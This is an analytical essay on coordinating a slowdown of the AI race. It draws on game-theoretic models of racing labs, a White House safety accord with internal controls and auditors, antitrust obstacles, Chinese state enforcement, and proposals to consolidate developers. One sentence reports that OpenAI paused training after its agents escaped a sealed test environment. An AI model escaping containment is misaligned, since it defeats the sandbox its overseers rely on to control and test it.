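A company that expects the race to be over within a few years cares little about later profits, so the second row is closer to AI. Twelve companies would have to catch a cheat within about six weeks, while five would have almost four months. (The model leaves out the shared danger, which gives companies another reason to comply, and the possibility that a short lead becomes permanent, which gives them a reason to cheat.)

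Fast detection can therefore make up for a larger number of companies. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to each lab, with offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Evaluators who could spot a secret training run within a month would be quick enough whether there were five companies or twelve.

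### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The text is one page long, and Gan lists the four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
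- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies do not have to publish the results.

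Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Four of the signatories had endorsed a slower pace two and a half weeks earlier, but the accord does not mention pace. OpenAI presented many new products on the day of the signing, and Anthropic had released another flagship model by early December.

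Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still put as much computing power as it likes into capability research and gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits could make each model safer, however. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing labs that spend a quarter of their computing power on safety face a 54% probability of catastrophe. Adding a common rule on the pace of research would cut that to 4%.

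### What one company's restraint achieves

A company that worries about the pace could also slow down alone. Gan calculates that if one of three equal labs cut its capability research almost to zero, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%.

| What the three labs do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One almost stops, and the others respond | 57% |
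| All follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

A lab that stops alone gives up nearly all its research but achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if applied to all three labs. A shared one-year delay achieves more, without causing any lab to fall behind the others.

The rivals' reaction also depends on how many there are. When one lab slows down slightly, the others become more likely to win. That makes each extra month of lead more valuable to them, but it also gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that, with N labs, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a losing lab keeps. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 15 for five and 120 for twelve. Below it, the others speed up. A company that slows down is therefore more likely to be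 followed in a small industry than in a crowded one, where its rivals could easily speed up instead.

Companies sometimes stop on their own. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a sealed test environment. But a company that stops to fix its own systems also protects its business. Pausing to let safety research catch up would be a greater sacrifice for the company and would mostly benefit others.

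### When rivals can respond

The labs in Gan's model cannot reward or punish one another for a later change of pace, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. A "safety threshold", representing the state of safety research, rises steadily in the background. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes this threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

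Whether the firms race depends mainly on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader goes as far beyond the threshold as it considers worthwhile, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and close to the threshold, both wait for safety research.

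Suppose each firm's profits grow at 20% a year when both race, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the danger is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. If that danger exceeds 10% a year, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever. They may still race, because a firm that pulls ahead gains more than one that advances level with its rival.

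At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back otherwise. Public statements could then matter even without penalties, because they change what each firm expects. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which no voluntary pledge on speed would last.

It also helps explain why offers to pause are conditional. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause also depends on what its competitors do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally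 slow" development.

If five companies each promise to pause once the other four do, they can all stop together without any of them falling behind the others. They need a shared definition of a pause and someone to confirm that it has begun. But if any of the five also waits for the Chinese developers, the pause depends on about 17 companies, and any one of them can prevent it.

Secrecy makes slowing down harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break a period of restraint. Leading developers use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Auditors who saw these models early could shorten the period of secrecy, but only if they were allowed to tell the other companies what they found. The accord contains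 no such arrangement. The model also has only two firms, so it is unclear how much harder pacing would be for twelve.

### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements.

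The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to what they call "collective restraint", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They would therefore forbid collective slowdowns, which achieve much more in Gan's model than the little a company achieves by slowing down alone.

They still have to show that the companies agreed to anything, since four executives can publicly support the same proposal without making a deal. If there was an agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price, saying that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

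Agreements on technical standards have a better chance under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that authorities should weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition, rather than treat them as automatically illegal. A shared limit on training probably falls somewhere between a safety standard and an agreement to restrict output.

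Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let labs discuss certain safety matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The White House has since given them a forum for some of these discussions. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, helps lead the task force behind the December deadlines, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission is therefore unlikely to object to meetings about audits, but the companies could still face private lawsuits.

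A few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can, but their agreement also looks more suspicious under antitrust law, because cartels work best in concentrated industries. A binding government rule would avoid this legal problem, but Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation. Chinese companies face a similar obstacle. China's antitrust regulator blocked a plan by polysilicon makers to buy up surplus capacity.

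### What Beijing can stop

The Chinese government has often stopped powerful companies at short notice. It halted Ant's share sale on 3 November 2020, ten days after Jack Ma's speech and two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, four days after the company listed its shares in New York. It also reversed a completed deal by ordering Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.

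Those orders targeted single companies or deals, but Beijing can also restrain a very fragmented industry. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. By the following February, the education ministry counted fewer than 10,000 tutoring centres in those subjects, down from 124,000. Some teachers carried on in secret and charged more.

The ban on bitcoin mining in the same year is a closer parallel, because mining also needs many specialised computers and a lot of electricity. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half in the spring to zero in July. By September it was back above 20%. Many miners had apparently kept working and hidden their locations.

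Beijing has had more trouble with industries that local governments want. In 2004 it shut down a huge steelworks that a company called Tieben was building in Jiangsu province. Local officials had helped the company divide the project into 22 smaller ones, so that none would need central approval. The government made an example of Tieben, yet national steel output roughly tripled over the next ten years. Restrictions on new shipyards worked better, because nobody could open one without a licence.

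AI partly resembles both industries. Provinces want data centres much as they wanted steelworks, which helps to explain why Xi's warnings about duplicated investment had so little effect. But a limit on frontier training would only need to cover a dozen or so well-known companies, most of them in a few large cities. These companies need tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, or must rent them from a foreign data centre, and either is much harder to hide than a shed full of bitcoin-mining machines.

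### Has Beijing slowed AI for safety?

The Chinese government has slowed AI developers down, but there is no publicly known case in which it stopped or delayed a model mainly because the model was too capable. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when it had regulators' approval. The rules behind that delay were mostly about the content a chatbot might produce.

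In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips instead. The companies were already short of computing power, so the order shows that Beijing will accept slower progress in AI for a goal it values more.

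Safety has not yet been such a goal. Z.ai itself announced the two-week delay to GLM-5.3, and the export controls that ministries proposed in October would give open models automatic licences. Officials now have the registration system, the legal powers and a written list of the dangers, so they could probably order a pause within days. But they would first have to believe that a model was dangerous enough to justify falling further behind the United States. State direction makes a slowdown quicker once the leadership wants one, but the leadership can just as easily order companies to speed up.

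### Washington can give orders too

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave security agencies up to 30 days to examine the most capable models before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the government gained no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 10 June, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block launches and should require testing for the gravest risks (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

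Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect on Amodei's own company. The department's licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Mythos 5. The department acted as fast as Beijing ever has against a technology company.

The order took only a single letter because one company ran the models on computers it controlled, which is how the American industry works. Five such letters would reach every American frontier developer. Beijing could not use a letter to withdraw a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Models already in use may therefore be easier to stop by order under the few-champion arrangement.

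The Commerce Department restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic could still train their successors and released one on 1 September. Neither government is known to have ordered a company to stop a training run because of the danger.

### Fewer developers as a remedy

Both countries could make restraint easier by reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the slowest pace in the table without any agreement, because it would bear all the danger and have nobody to overtake. One developer is also easier to inspect and needs no antitrust waiver.

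China has begun to move in this direction, partly through state investment. Besides its stake in DeepSeek, the state has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, which gives it a seat on the board. A director can learn about a dangerous model early and object to its release. But the state also has a financial interest in the company's success, and officials who invested to catch up with America are unlikely to use their seat to slow the company down.

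Beijing could also merge companies. In 2015 it combined its two big train makers, which had been undercutting each other abroad, into CRRC. Both had private shareholders, but the state held a controlling stake in each, which made the merger easier. But in February 2025 two state-owned carmakers, Changan in Chongqing and Dongfeng in Wuhan, announced plans that would have brought them together, and by June the merger had been called off. Each is a major employer in its home city, and a merger would have put jobs and tax revenue there at risk. Merging private AI companies with different provincial backers would probably be even harder.

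Proposals for the United States go further. Some people want a single public project to take over the development of AGI from private companies. In 2024 the research group Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* It considered three effects:

- **Racing.** One project would end the race among Western companies. By pooling their chips it might also lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time for safety. But China might see the project as a threat and speed up.
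- **Security.** A government could protect one project better than several companies protect themselves. The project would also attract more determined spies, and a government could require better security from several companies without merging them.
- **Power.** Whoever controlled the project would have far more capable AI than anyone else in the West. Several companies at a similar level can check one another, and their customers can choose between them.

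Forethought found it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but leaned against one, mainly because of the concentration of power. That seems right when the government running the project is also its only check. China's railway ministry owned, operated and regulated the country's high-speed trains before the Wenzhou crash, and a government AI project could combine the same roles and keep its work secret. It would also have no competitor whose disclosures might prompt it to search its own records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's incident in July.

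A public project need not be slow, either. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because American and British scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds because of this news. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to reach AGI first. A project with that mandate would still be competing in the race, on a larger scale.

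A cautious American project would still have a Chinese rival. If each country merged its developers into one, two equal competitors would remain. In Gan's illustrative figures, the probability of catastrophe with two labs is 53%, and in Polborn's model, two is the most dangerous number of rivals. Consolidation removes the races inside each country, but the two governments would still have to reach an agreement.

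A merger would help most if it made that agreement easier to enforce. Domestically, a binding rule with shared inspectors could achieve much of what a merger would, and the companies could still check one another. The rule would also be easier to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Two governments, many companies

Trump and Xi discussed AI in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The leaders have not announced any limit on training.

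Only two governments would have to sign such a limit, but it would have to bind about 17 frontier developers. Each government could enforce it at home with its own methods, so companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would not need to trust each other. But each government would have to believe that the other was not protecting a favoured company. China's larger number of developers makes this harder to check, and a secret American government project would too.

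An agreement among American companies alone could not last as long. Chinese models are three to 14 months behind American ones, depending on the measure. If every American developer stopped for a year while Chinese companies kept up their usual pace, the American lead would probably disappear. Chinese progress might slow, though, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have no new ones to copy. A pause of two or three months would carry much less risk and still give outside evaluators enough time to examine a new model properly.

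Governments trying to slow AI development may find it more useful to count data centres than companies. A frontier training run needs a very large data centre, whoever owns the model, and the site's demand for electricity is hard to conceal. If two governments could inspect each other's largest sites, they would not need to know how many start-ups each country had. They would need other countries to cooperate, though, because Chinese companies already rent advanced chips abroad.
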